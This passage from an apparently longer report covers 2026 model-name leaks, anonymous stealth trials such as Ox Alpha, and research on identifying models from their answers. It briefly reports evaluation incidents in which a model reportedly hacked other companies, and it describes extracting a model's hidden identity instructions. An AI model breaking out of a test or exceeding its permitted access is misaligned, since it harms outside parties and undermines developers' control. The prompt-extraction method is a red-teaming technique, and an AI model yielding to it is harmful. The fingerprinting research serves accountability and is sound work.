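The first two public accounts were Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a post by OpenAI (2026). On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named three developers that had used Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had known since the end of July but thought the matter did not require public disclosure. The news about Google came fifty days after the first announcement.

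According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, all the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue as the first. The issue came from a single test scenario, but to the public it looked like one developer after another losing control of a model. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that this made it largely a problem of managing a supplier. Anyone counting announcements would have counted the same fault several times and, in mid-August, missed one of the affected developers.

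Irregular timed its report to follow its customers' public comments. A vendor has reason to do this because it depends on its customers and may owe them confidentiality. An access leak at a shared vendor might be disclosed the same way. The vendor could know about the whole problem while each developer decided separately whether to publish its part. If one developer thought disclosure unnecessary, as Google did, the public might never learn that its model was involved.

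When developers share a vendor, serious faults can become less frequent but affect more developers at once, leaving the average number affected unchanged. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and a fault affects all of its customers. If four developers use four different vendors and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance that all four are affected is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If they all use the same vendor, both chances are 5%. The expected number of developers affected is 0.2 a year either way.

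Sharing a vendor can also help security, because one repair at the vendor can protect every customer. Irregular had fixed the problem before Anthropic's first announcement. A specialist with several large customers may also be able to afford better security than four small firms could, but the developers would need to check that its security is actually better.

### Names in catalogues, bills and settings

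Companies that sell or host a model have to prepare their systems before it launches. They may add its name to a catalogue, create a billing entry for it, or set up a switch that turns it on for employees before customers. If outsiders see any of this early, that is an information leak.

Four names appeared in this way in October and November 2026. Fable 5.5 appeared in a catalogue on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and GPT-6.1 Terra in staff settings at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in responses from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Gemini 4 Neon in Google Cloud billing. Only the first two names came from a partner's systems, while the other two came from the developers' own services.

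These traces suggest different things about a model's progress. A billing entry suggests that somebody was preparing to charge for the model, which usually happens fairly late. Engineers may create a staff setting much earlier, for a model they only want to try out. A name in response data is better evidence that a working model exists, since servers commonly attach a model's name to the answers they return. However, a developer can replace the checkpoint behind a name or point a new name at an old model.

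At least two of the four named models were released to the public. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by early December. On 5 December, Anthropic's strongest public model was still Fable 5.2, and there was no sign that Fable 5.5 had been released. Anthropic could still release the model under that name, rename it or drop it.

### Anthropic's exposed drafts, March 2026

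Anthropic's own mistake revealed much more about a model than a name in a catalogue would have. On 26 March 2026, twelve days before the Glasswing announcement, Fortune found that unpublished material from Anthropic's website was open to the public. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post about a new model, details of a private event for chief executives, and many old images and banners.

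Anthropic used an outside company's content management system (CMS), a program for storing and publishing web pages. The system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and anyone who knew how to request files could get them without logging in. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and closed off the files after Fortune contacted it. Anthropic was responsible for setting up the supplier's software properly, and the files could be exposed without a contractor or partner misusing anything.

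The draft announcement described Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had finished training. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company also claimed that Mythos scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The leak gave no one a way to test these claims.

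There was little doubt about who had made the model. Two researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found and reviewed the material in Anthropic's file store. Within hours, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early-access customers, which verified the model's origin in the strict sense.

The model's name was less certain. The drafts also referred to Capybara, which Anthropic described as a new tier of models above Opus. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported two versions of the same post, one for each name. In the second, somebody had replaced Mythos with Capybara in the title and body but left "Claude Mythos" in the subtitle. Anthropic was apparently choosing between two names for one model, so a reader who saw only the second version could easily have expected a product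 called Claude Capybara.

Much of the rest of the draft proved accurate. Anthropic had planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software against attacks, and it did so through Glasswing. It had also warned that the model was very expensive to run and would need to be more efficient before any general release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use in June, it charged 60% less per token than it had for Mythos Preview. The lower price fits that plan, though prices are only a rough guide to running costs and Fable 5 was a newer model.

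| Trace in 2026 | What people could reasonably infer | What the developer later released |
|---|---|---|
| Draft posts in Anthropic's file store, March | Anthropic was preparing to launch a model called Claude Mythos or Capybara | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations, on 7 April |
| Fable 5.5 in an Azure catalogue, October or November | Microsoft was preparing to offer a newer Fable model | Nothing known under this name by 5 December |
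| GPT-6.1 Terra in GitHub staff settings, October or November | GitHub employees were testing an OpenAI model, or preparing to | Not established |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex responses, October or November | OpenAI was running a model under this name | GPT-6.2 Astra, public by early December |
| Gemini 4 Neon in Google Cloud billing, October or November | Google was preparing to charge for the model | Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November |

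### What a trace can establish

The first check is whether the trace was real. If other people can open the same catalogue page, they don't have to trust the person who found it. A screenshot is weaker evidence, and it may be all that remains after the company removes the entry. A copy in an independent web archive would be better than a screenshot, but archives usually can't save pages that require a login, such as staff settings.

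A genuine entry shows that somebody with access to the system put the name there. Readers can often reasonably infer that the model exists or that the company plans to offer one, but an employee may have made a mistake or added a placeholder for an unfinished model. The name alone is no evidence of how good the model is or when it will launch, and it doesn't establish that anyone outside the company has used it.

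It is hard to infer when a launch will happen, even from a late step such as a billing entry, because companies prepare at different speeds. Some traces appear just before the launch. Nolan cites the names of new iPhones, which appeared in a public file on Apple's website hours before their launch in 2018.

A developer may also release a model under a different name from the one it used internally. In March 2026, The Decoder described reports that OpenAI was preparing a model with the code name Spud. Someone who later searched for a product called Spud might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had cancelled it. The same problem affects Oceanus, which Anthropic may have released as Mythos 5. Outsiders need the developer's confirmation or evidence from the models themselves to connect an old name with a new product.

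The table can't show how often leaked names turn into products, because people are more likely to remember a name that later appeared in a launch announcement than one that never did. A fair estimate would require a list of every name people found, recorded before anyone knew the outcome, and enough time to see which ones shipped. It would also need a rule for models that shipped under a different name.

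A trace that reveals nothing about a model's abilities may still help someone gain access to the model, as Anthropic's naming format helped the Discord group. Developers therefore have reason to keep names and addresses private, but they still need to check who has permission to use each model.

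## Anonymous models in public use and how they were identified

Outsiders in an anonymous trial can use a model without knowing who made it, whereas a leaked catalogue entry reveals only a model's name.

### How anonymous trials work

OpenRouter passes requests to models from many companies through a single API. Under its Stealth Program, a developer can offer a model there for a limited time under a code name. The 14 September version of OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) lets OpenRouter withhold the provider's name if the provider asks. In exchange for free access, users allow OpenRouter to pass their prompts and the model's answers to the provider. If a model's listing mentions training, the provider also keeps the prompts and answers in full and may train the model on them.

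OpenRouter gives the provider a hash instead of each user's identity, so the provider can tell that two prompts came from the same person but not who that person is. OpenRouter's contracts also forbid the provider from trying to find out. Neither measure removes names or company code from the text of a prompt.

The licence describes stealth models as "developed by, or licensed to" the provider, so the company running an anonymous model may not have trained it. A tester who correctly identifies whose servers run the model could still be wrong about who made it.

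On LMArena, a site for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and only then sees their names. For an unreleased model, the site may show a code name even after the vote. LMArena knows which developer supplied the model, and it warns visitors that it may share their conversations with developers and publish some of them.

Voters on LMArena see only a model's answers, but OpenRouter's API also returns the number of tokens in each prompt and answer. These counts have been among the best clues to a model's origin.

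### Why developers hide their names

Some developers release models anonymously to get opinions that don't depend on their reputation. According to GeekPark (极客公园, 2026), in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”*, OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah explained that one trial was meant to show how people used and rated a model without knowing who had made it. Programmers who know the maker might forgive a famous company's mistakes, or never try a model from a company they have barely heard of. GeekPark suggested that many Chinese developers are overlooked abroad in this way, and that a free model with a mysterious name attracts people who would have ignored it under its real name.

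Guessing about who made an anonymous model brings publicity. The developer also learns things from public use that its own benchmarks can't measure, such as which tasks people give the model and whether the servers can handle the traffic.

Anonymity can distort leaderboards, because a developer can test several versions of a model under different code names and publish only the best result. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

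Arselene Sakly, a computing engineer, argued in *Mystery AI model sparks debate over transparency and ethics* (Lamari, 2026) that users should know who developed a powerful model, what data shaped it and what happens to their conversations. A platform could give users some of this information without naming the maker, for example by stating which country the servers are in and how long the provider keeps prompts.

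### Ox Alpha, August 2026

Ox Alpha appeared on Thursday 20 August on OpenRouter, the coding tools OpenCode and Cline, and a portal run by the AI company Nous Research, according to *How to Use GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). It was free, accepted text, images and video, and could take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, enough for several long novels. OpenCode promised a week of almost unlimited use and said the provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), described the developer as a third party that had "chosen to remain anonymous during this preview".

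People soon suspected Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. It had released GLM-5.3 six days earlier, and in February it had tested GLM-5 on OpenRouter under the name Pony Alpha. Others expected a new Gemini model because several Google employees had been posting vague hints.

By Friday the GLM theory was losing support. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, posted that people seemed "less sure of anything" than before. Сизов (Sizov, 2026) recounts in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* that the technology site Wccftech published an article favouring GLM, then added an update suggesting that Ox Alpha was an unreleased model from Microsoft's MAI family. One Reddit post argued that Ox Alpha couldn't be Chinese, and another expressed high confidence that it was.

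The theory that Microsoft made Ox Alpha rested largely on the model's tokeniser. Someone thought its token counts matched those of cl100k_base, a tokeniser that OpenAI built and made public. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, treated this as evidence that the model was Microsoft's forthcoming MAI 2 rather than a Chinese company's model. The promised capacity probably also made the theory more plausible, since few companies seemed able to give away 100 trillion tokens a day.

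A match with cl100k_base was compatible with GLM. Zhipu's researchers wrote in their 2024 paper on the ChatGLM models that they had built the GLM-4 tokeniser by merging the tokens of cl100k_base with Chinese and other multilingual tokens they had learned separately. The two tokenisers should therefore split much English text in the same way. Chinese text would have been a better test because they should often split it differently.

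On Saturday 22 August, it was still unclear who had made the model. Constantin (2026) described Z.ai as the leading theory and Microsoft as the competing one in *A free AI model is winning over developers*.

Better evidence for GLM came out by Sunday. The developer unclecode had built modelprint, a browser tool that sends nine test requests to an API and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four that compared token counts (Riley, 2026, *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*). No other company's best candidate matched on more than two of those four. Unclecode warned that such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a company can run two different models on the same system.

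On the same day, Dan Petrovic published Dejan's *Ox Alpha is GLM*. He had got the model to reveal hidden instructions to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. When he sent those instructions back as an ordinary message, the model replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai, and would not take on a false identity.

Petrovic also compared writing style with a compression program. Such a program shortens a file by storing repeated patterns only once, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when it compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

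NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

If the lengths were 1,000 bytes for x, 1,200 for y and 1,900 for the two together, the distance would be (1,900 − 1,000) / 1,200, or 0.75. Texts with more in common have smaller distances.

Petrovic compared 14 answers from Ox Alpha with 293 reference texts from five known models. For each answer, the five nearest reference texts determined which model it most resembled. Seven answers matched GLM-5.3, three matched Claude Opus 5, two matched Gemini 3.7 Flash, and one each matched GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each answer were equally likely to match any of the five models, a model named in advance would match seven or more answers about 1.2% of the time. The result favoured GLM-5.3 over the other four, but the test could not have identified a Microsoft model, the main rival candidate, because none was included.

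Impressions from ordinary use remained unreliable. The programmer hrbrmstr (2026) had used Ox Alpha in a daily workflow and then switched that workflow to GLM-5.3, but on 24 August still doubted that Ox Alpha came from an Asia-Pacific company. GeekPark reported the same day that GLM was the most popular guess. Testers had noticed that Ox Alpha resembled GLM in its tokeniser, its error messages about reasoning settings, and how it arranged its answers under fixed conditions.

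Two other sources linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai before the confirmation. TinyFish's *221,000 developers sent their code to a model* described a stack trace (the list of program steps that a server may print when it fails) that pointed to Z.ai's systems, and an error code, 1214, that matched Z.ai's API. It also reported that the model matched GLM-5.3 on all 30 tokeniser tests and all 95 vocabulary tests. Di Zhang posted on X that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, the exact name Z.ai later used. Tabbit's *OpenRouter Ox Alpha stealth model specs* rightly labelled that post unofficial. Zhang cited only a "source", so he may have heard the name rather than worked it out.

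Z.ai identified Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash on Wednesday 26 August, six days after the model appeared. Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) described it as "Previously previewed as Ox Alpha", and OpenRouter's model page, *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026), confirms this. Z.ai also released the weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), so outsiders could compare a known copy's answers with those they had saved from the trial.

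Most early guesses of GLM were right about the family but vague or wrong about the specific model. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter had suggested that Ox Alpha was an upgraded GLM-5.3 because it could handle images and video. GLM-5.3-Flash had those abilities but only 320 billion weights, compared with GLM-5.3's 743 billion.

Z.ai used the trial to test its hardware as well as to find out what programmers thought. It ran Ox Alpha entirely on Chinese-made chips, its first attempt to put a cluster of them under heavy public traffic, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Z.ai did not say which chips it used. By 25 August the model had processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, twice as many as its nearest competitor over seven days.

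Early test scores also overstated Ox Alpha's ability. The developer Ben Davis measured a score above 80% on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, against 65% for Claude Fable 5. He warned that ten tasks were very few. A larger test by other users put Ox Alpha at about 63%. Anyone who used the first score to guess which companies could have built the model would have focused too much on the strongest ones.

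### The dispute over Ox Alpha's prompts

OpenRouter and OpenCode made different promises about what happened to prompts sent to Ox Alpha. According to OpenRouter's listing, the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. But Riley found that OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous models allowed training, evaluation and improvement. OpenCode advertised that the provider kept nothing.

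Both platforms could have been right if Z.ai had a separate arrangement with each, but users couldn't check this and didn't know which company to ask. OpenRouter's September licence is clearer, since it allows providers to train on users' material only if the model's listing discloses it. Ox Alpha's listing now names Z.ai and repeats that the company kept the prompts and does not train on them, but it gives no date for deleting them.

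A provider that keeps prompts may be able to read them even if it doesn't train on them. According to TinyFish, 221,000 developers had sent code to Ox Alpha. Some of that code presumably belonged to their employers.

The maker's identity also mattered legally. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on its Entity List, and exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods, software or technology to companies on that list. A business testing Ox Alpha in its first six days couldn't know whether the model's maker was on the list. One Reddit user quoted by GeekPark pointed out that a company's approval process may also take longer than the trial.

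### Earlier models under code names

Public guesses about earlier models were often right, but the best-known mistake, over Hunter Alpha, spread widely.

| Code name and first appearance | Leading public guess | Main clues | Maker and model | Days until confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot, April 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-5; some people suspected a retrained GPT-2 | The model's own statements, OpenAI's special tokens, an error message | OpenAI, a version of GPT-4o | About 15 |
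| Quasar Alpha, April 2025 | A new OpenAI model | Tokeniser, format of tool calls | OpenAI, an early GPT-4.1 | 11 |
| Pony Alpha, February 2026 | GLM-5 | Token counts, expected launch date | Z.ai, GLM-5 | 5 |
| Hunter Alpha, March 2026 | DeepSeek V4; others guessed GLM-6 | Size, context length, stated knowledge cut-off | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 |
| Elephant Alpha, April 2026 | Not established | Not established | Ant Group's Inclusion AI, Ling-2.6-flash | Not established |
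| HappyHorse, April 2026 | Not established | Not established | Alibaba, HappyHorse | A few |

OpenAI tested gpt2-chatbot on LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena). Within days, a rate-limit error on the site exposed details of OpenAI's API. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, it confirmed that it had tested a version under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", which had appeared about a week after gpt2-chatbot. The shared name strongly suggests that the first gpt2-chatbot was also linked to GPT-4o.

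OpenRouter had about 24 hours to remove signs of OpenAI from Quasar Alpha's API responses. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how staff disguised the error messages and changed the identifiers attached to answers. They expected expert users to recognise the tokeniser and the format of tool calls (structured requests a model makes to other programs), and some did. OpenRouter aimed only to stop the name spreading before OpenAI was ready.

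Many people took Hunter Alpha for a DeepSeek model. It appeared on 11 March with a listed size of a trillion weights and a context of a million tokens, which fitted rumours about DeepSeek V4. A week later, Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) described developers as split between DeepSeek V4 and Zhipu's GLM-6. Xiaomi then claimed the model as its own, but in August the DeepLearning.AI newsletter still described Hunter Alpha as V4's debut and used this as a reason to suspect DeepSeek of making Ox Alpha.

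HappyHorse, a video-generation model, appeared on a comparison site run by Artificial Analysis and reached first place, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou, before Alibaba said the model was its own. Viewers saw finished videos rather than API responses, so they had no token counts or error codes to examine.

OpenRouter has also revealed that Space Bunny Alpha was MiniMax M3.1 Flash and that Union Alpha was Pareto, from a company called Unbiased. As with leaked names, people judging from the cases they remember probably overestimate how often the public learns an anonymous model's identity.

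### What each clue is worth

A reasonable ranking of the evidence of an anonymous model's identity, from strongest to weakest, is exposed identifiers, error formats, tokeniser behaviour, style, the model's stated name, and its knowledge cut-off. This ranking assumes a typical example of each, and there are exceptions. For example, a long answer that matches a known model's word for word can be better evidence than an error message in a common format.

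An exposed identifier, such as a company's internal server name in a stack trace, is useful evidence because few things other than the company's involvement would explain it. But it mainly shows who runs the server, which may not be who built the model. If the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model, and that company's identifiers will appear in the errors. A hoaxer with a private server could also plant a false name.

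An error format can help identify a model's origin when only one company uses it, as may be true of Z.ai's numbered codes. Many companies copy OpenAI's format so that customers can switch to them easily. vLLM, a popular free program for running models, also begins its response identifiers with "chatcmpl-", a prefix that Roo Code called a "dead giveaway" for OpenAI. An intermediary can also rewrite errors, as OpenRouter did for Quasar Alpha.

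Tokenisers are harder to disguise because a model learns to work with particular tokens during training, so a developer can't simply swap in a different tokeniser for the trial. An outsider can test one by sending "hello", then "hello elephant", and subtracting the first token count from the second. The difference is the number of tokens the added word uses. Subtracting also cancels out the tokens from any hidden instructions that the provider adds to every prompt.

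davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, used this method on 17 strings of text, two days after the model appeared. The counts matched GLM-4's tokeniser on 16 strings, Qwen2.5's on 11, and those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on 10 each. Ten matches out of 17 sounds fairly good for a wrong answer, but six of the strings gave the same count under all four tokenisers and so couldn't distinguish between them. On the remaining 11 strings, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five times, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four times each.

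The most useful strings were ones that tokenisers split differently. A run of 15 digits took nine tokens for Pony Alpha and GLM-4, 15 for Qwen2.5, and five for the other two models. A pair of special markers from GLM's own format took two tokens for Pony Alpha and GLM-4 but at least six for the others.

GLM-4's token counts differed from Pony Alpha's only on a string of three emoji, which took seven tokens for Pony Alpha and nine for GLM-4. davedean took this as a sign that Pony Alpha was a newer GLM model with a slightly changed tokeniser. He was right about the model, but the mismatch was weak evidence because a match would also have fitted his theory.

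Token counts usually identify a model family rather than a specific model, and families can share a tokeniser. For instance, Mistral retrained Llama 2 to make the model that leaked as Miqu, and a company that retrains another's model normally keeps that model's tokeniser. Token counts also can't match a model to a tokeniser that the tester leaves out. davedean compared Pony Alpha's counts against four tokenisers, and Xiaomi's was not among them.

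An anonymous model's writing style can help a tester identify it, but distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also transfer phrases and layout. The provider's hidden instructions can change the style too. Programs that identify models from their answers have had some success in controlled experiments, but a few striking phrases noticed by a user are much weaker evidence.

A model's statement of its own name can come from its instructions, from deliberate training or from other models' answers in its training data. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Ox Alpha's statement was better evidence than usual because it contradicted the model's instructions and so could not have come from them. Ox Alpha could still have been another company's model trained on GLM's answers.

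The knowledge cut-off, the date at which a model's training data ends, is the weakest of these clues. Many models released around the same time have similar cut-offs, and a model's answer about its own cut-off is often wrong. Reuters reported that Hunter Alpha's stated cut-off was May 2025, the same as that of DeepSeek's chatbot. Asking about dated events is more informative than asking for the cut-off, but it can't distinguish between models from two companies that collected their data at the same time.

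Even a correct guess about a model's internal design might point to the wrong company, because developers can copy attention methods from published papers. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.3-Flash combines GLM's own design with an attention method from Moonshot's Kimi models and components from DeepSeek.

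### Combining clues

Several weak clues can make a strong case, but only if they don't all have the same cause. A tester can combine them using Bayes' rule, starting with a prior probability for each possible maker and multiplying it by the probability of seeing the clue if that maker built the model. The tester then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

The numbers in this example are invented. Five companies, A to E, might have made an anonymous model, and a tester gives them priors of 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The tester then finds that the model's token counts on English text match A's tokeniser. The tester thinks the chance of this match is 90% if A made the model and 30% if B did, because B sometimes builds on A's models. The chance is 10% if any of the others made it.

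For A, 0.30 × 0.90 is 0.27. The results for the others are 0.09, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and all five results add up to 0.40. A's new probability is therefore 0.27 / 0.40, or 67.5%.

The tester next tries Chinese text, and the counts match A's tokeniser again. A model that uses A's tokeniser will match in both languages, so after the English match, the Chinese match was likely whoever made the model. If its chance was 95% for A, 90% for B and 50% for each of the others, A's probability rises only to 71.7%. It would rise to 88.7% if the Chinese match were an independent clue with the same chances as the English match.

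| Company | Prior | After the English match | After both, if independent | After both, if related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 67.5% | 88.7% | 71.7% |
| B | 30% | 22.5% | 9.9% | 22.7% |
| C | 20% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| D | 10% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| E | 10% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

If the tester wrongly treats the matches as independent, the chance that A is not the maker appears to be 11% when it is really 28%. More token counts would not help much, because B would also explain them well. The tester would learn more from an error code that only A's servers produce. The calculation also considers only five companies, so it would miss a sixth. In the same way, a debate over whether DeepSeek or Zhipu made a model could leave out Xiaomi.

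TinyFish counted four independent classes of evidence about Ox Alpha, but these also overlap. The 30 tokeniser matches and the 95 vocabulary matches both follow from using GLM's tokeniser, and the stack trace and the error code may both come from the same server software. That leaves closer to two independent clues, one about the model and one about the servers. Together they made a good case for Z.ai, since a rival would have had to use GLM's tokeniser and run its model on Z.ai's systems to produce both.

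## Experiments in recognising a model from its answers

The people who identified Ox Alpha had token counts and error codes, but somebody who sees only a model's text has to judge from the wording. Researchers have measured how well this works by collecting answers from known models, hiding the names and counting how often a method recovers them. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes methods that analyse existing text from those that send the model specially designed questions. Sending questions requires live access to the model, which somebody who has only screenshots doesn't have.

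### One-word answers

Very short answers can help identify a model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models the same 96 questions, eight times each. Nearly all the questions took the form "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models tend to give the same popular answers, but each has some unusual ones that it repeats. A model that answers "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) where most answer "lavender" will probably do so again.

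The method starts with a count of how often each known model gave each answer. It then estimates how probable an unknown model's answers would be if they came from each known model in turn, and picks the model that makes them most probable. The estimate for a single answer is

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

where n is the number of times the known model gave that answer, N is the number of answers on record from that model for that question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. Adding 0.1 stops a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out. If N is 6 and V is 20, a model that answered "petrichor" five times gets 5.1/8, or about 64%, and a model that never did gets 0.1/8, or 1.25%. One "petrichor" then favours the first model by 51 to 1.

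The method named the exact model 92.5% of the time when given one answer to each of 40 questions, compared with 1.1% for random guessing. Accuracy was 28.1% with five questions and 98.4% with all 96. Parikh built the profiles from six of each model's eight answers and tested on the other two, so no answer was used both to build a profile and to test it. A separate test used ten models on another company's servers under random code names. The method identified all ten, although with so few models the true rate could plausibly be as low as 69%.

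In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Bruckner used even less text, measuring single-token answers from 165 models. Bruckner assigned 59.5% of the models to the right family, against 18.4% by chance, and also tested whether two sets of answers came from the same model. With the threshold set to make the rates of false matches and missed matches equal, both rates were 7.3%.

Requests for random numbers also work, because models are bad at producing random output. According to Parikh, a system called IRIS, which prompts models for coin tosses and random digits, identified 45 models with 90% accuracy from 16 requests. FLIPS, which uses random strings of zeros and ones, reached 96% on 237 "instances", with the same model counted separately for each set of hidden instructions. The studies used different models and definitions of success, so their percentages don't show which method is best.

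### Longer answers and writing style

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) showed that eight well-chosen prompts could distinguish 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy. The prompts included a question about the size of the model's training data, a request for bomb-making instructions (models word their refusals differently) and a greeting in a mixture of French, English and Spanish. An existing language model converted each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learned to identify the version from the eight lists. Three prompts were enough for about 90% accuracy.

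The researchers varied the models' hidden instructions and other settings, and tested the network only on settings not used in its training. Its lowest accuracy, about 85%, was for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with a version that another company had trained further. A defence that replaced some of a model's most revealing answers with answers from other models cut accuracy by more than half. A tester could largely get around this by choosing different questions, and 30 ordinary requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, still gave about 90% accuracy.

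Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) identified models without special questions in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 answers each from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, trained a classifier on 10,000 per model and tested it on the rest. Given a single answer, the classifier identified which of the five models had written it 97.1% of the time. They then altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

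| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Text without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The answer translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with the text removed | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice evidently helps more than word order in identifying a model, and a model's choice of content survives translation. A leaker who paraphrases a model's answers before posting them may therefore still leave clues to which model wrote them. The experiments somewhat favoured the tester, though, because each classifier had trained on text altered in the same way.

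The classifier was much less accurate at telling closely related models apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, it identified the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. This matters for leaks because someone who already suspects that a model is Anthropic's usually wants to know whether it is the unreleased model or its predecessor.

Copies with rounded weights were even harder to distinguish. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell four models from their rounded copies. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. This is a problem for a customer who suspects a provider of supplying a cheap copy, but it may help in tracing a leaked file like Miqu, since rounding the weights seems to leave the style intact.

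### Asking a model who made it

The simplest test is to ask the model its name, but the answer is often wrong. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. These counts overlap because some models named different developers on different occasions. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models identified themselves consistently, and found that the wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

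*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes errors beyond names, in which models claim another model's abilities or link to another product's documentation. A user who asks a model several questions about itself may get consistent answers that describe the wrong model, all learned from the same training data.

In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified it as GPT-4, while answers from the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified it as Phi. Because famous models' answers are common in training data, a claim to be ChatGPT is probably weaker evidence of a model's origin than a claim to be an obscure model.

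When Cai and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction. Even truthful answers rarely gave more than the model's family and developer. Fewer than 5% of answers were correct when the question was how many weights the model had or how much those weights had been rounded.

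A false answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini's claim to be GPT-4 distinguishes it from Phi-3-medium if the tester has already questioned both models. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" the most dependable question of this type because hidden instructions affected its answer less than the answer to "What's your name?".

### Testing whether two models are the same

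*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a service gives the same range of answers as a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. The tester needs this copy, known as the reference, but doesn't need a list of other candidate models.

The tester begins by sending the same prompts to both, with the same settings, and collecting several answers to each. In the main experiments there were 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, or about 250 answers from each side. The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

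average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble a reference answer about as much as it resembles another answer from the service, so the distance should be close to zero.

Two sets of answers from the same model will differ somewhat by chance, so the tester needs to know how much distance to expect. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%, the tester concludes that the service and the reference differ. A tester who can run the reference cheaply may instead draw many pairs of sets from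 it and measure the distance between the two sets in each pair.

A small example shows why the number of answers matters. Suppose that, when prompted for a colour, the reference gives "teal, teal, blue" and the service gives "blue, red, red". A pair of answers scores 1 if the words are the same and 0 if they aren't. One pair in three matches within each set, and one in nine matches between the sets. The distance is 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/9, or 4/9.

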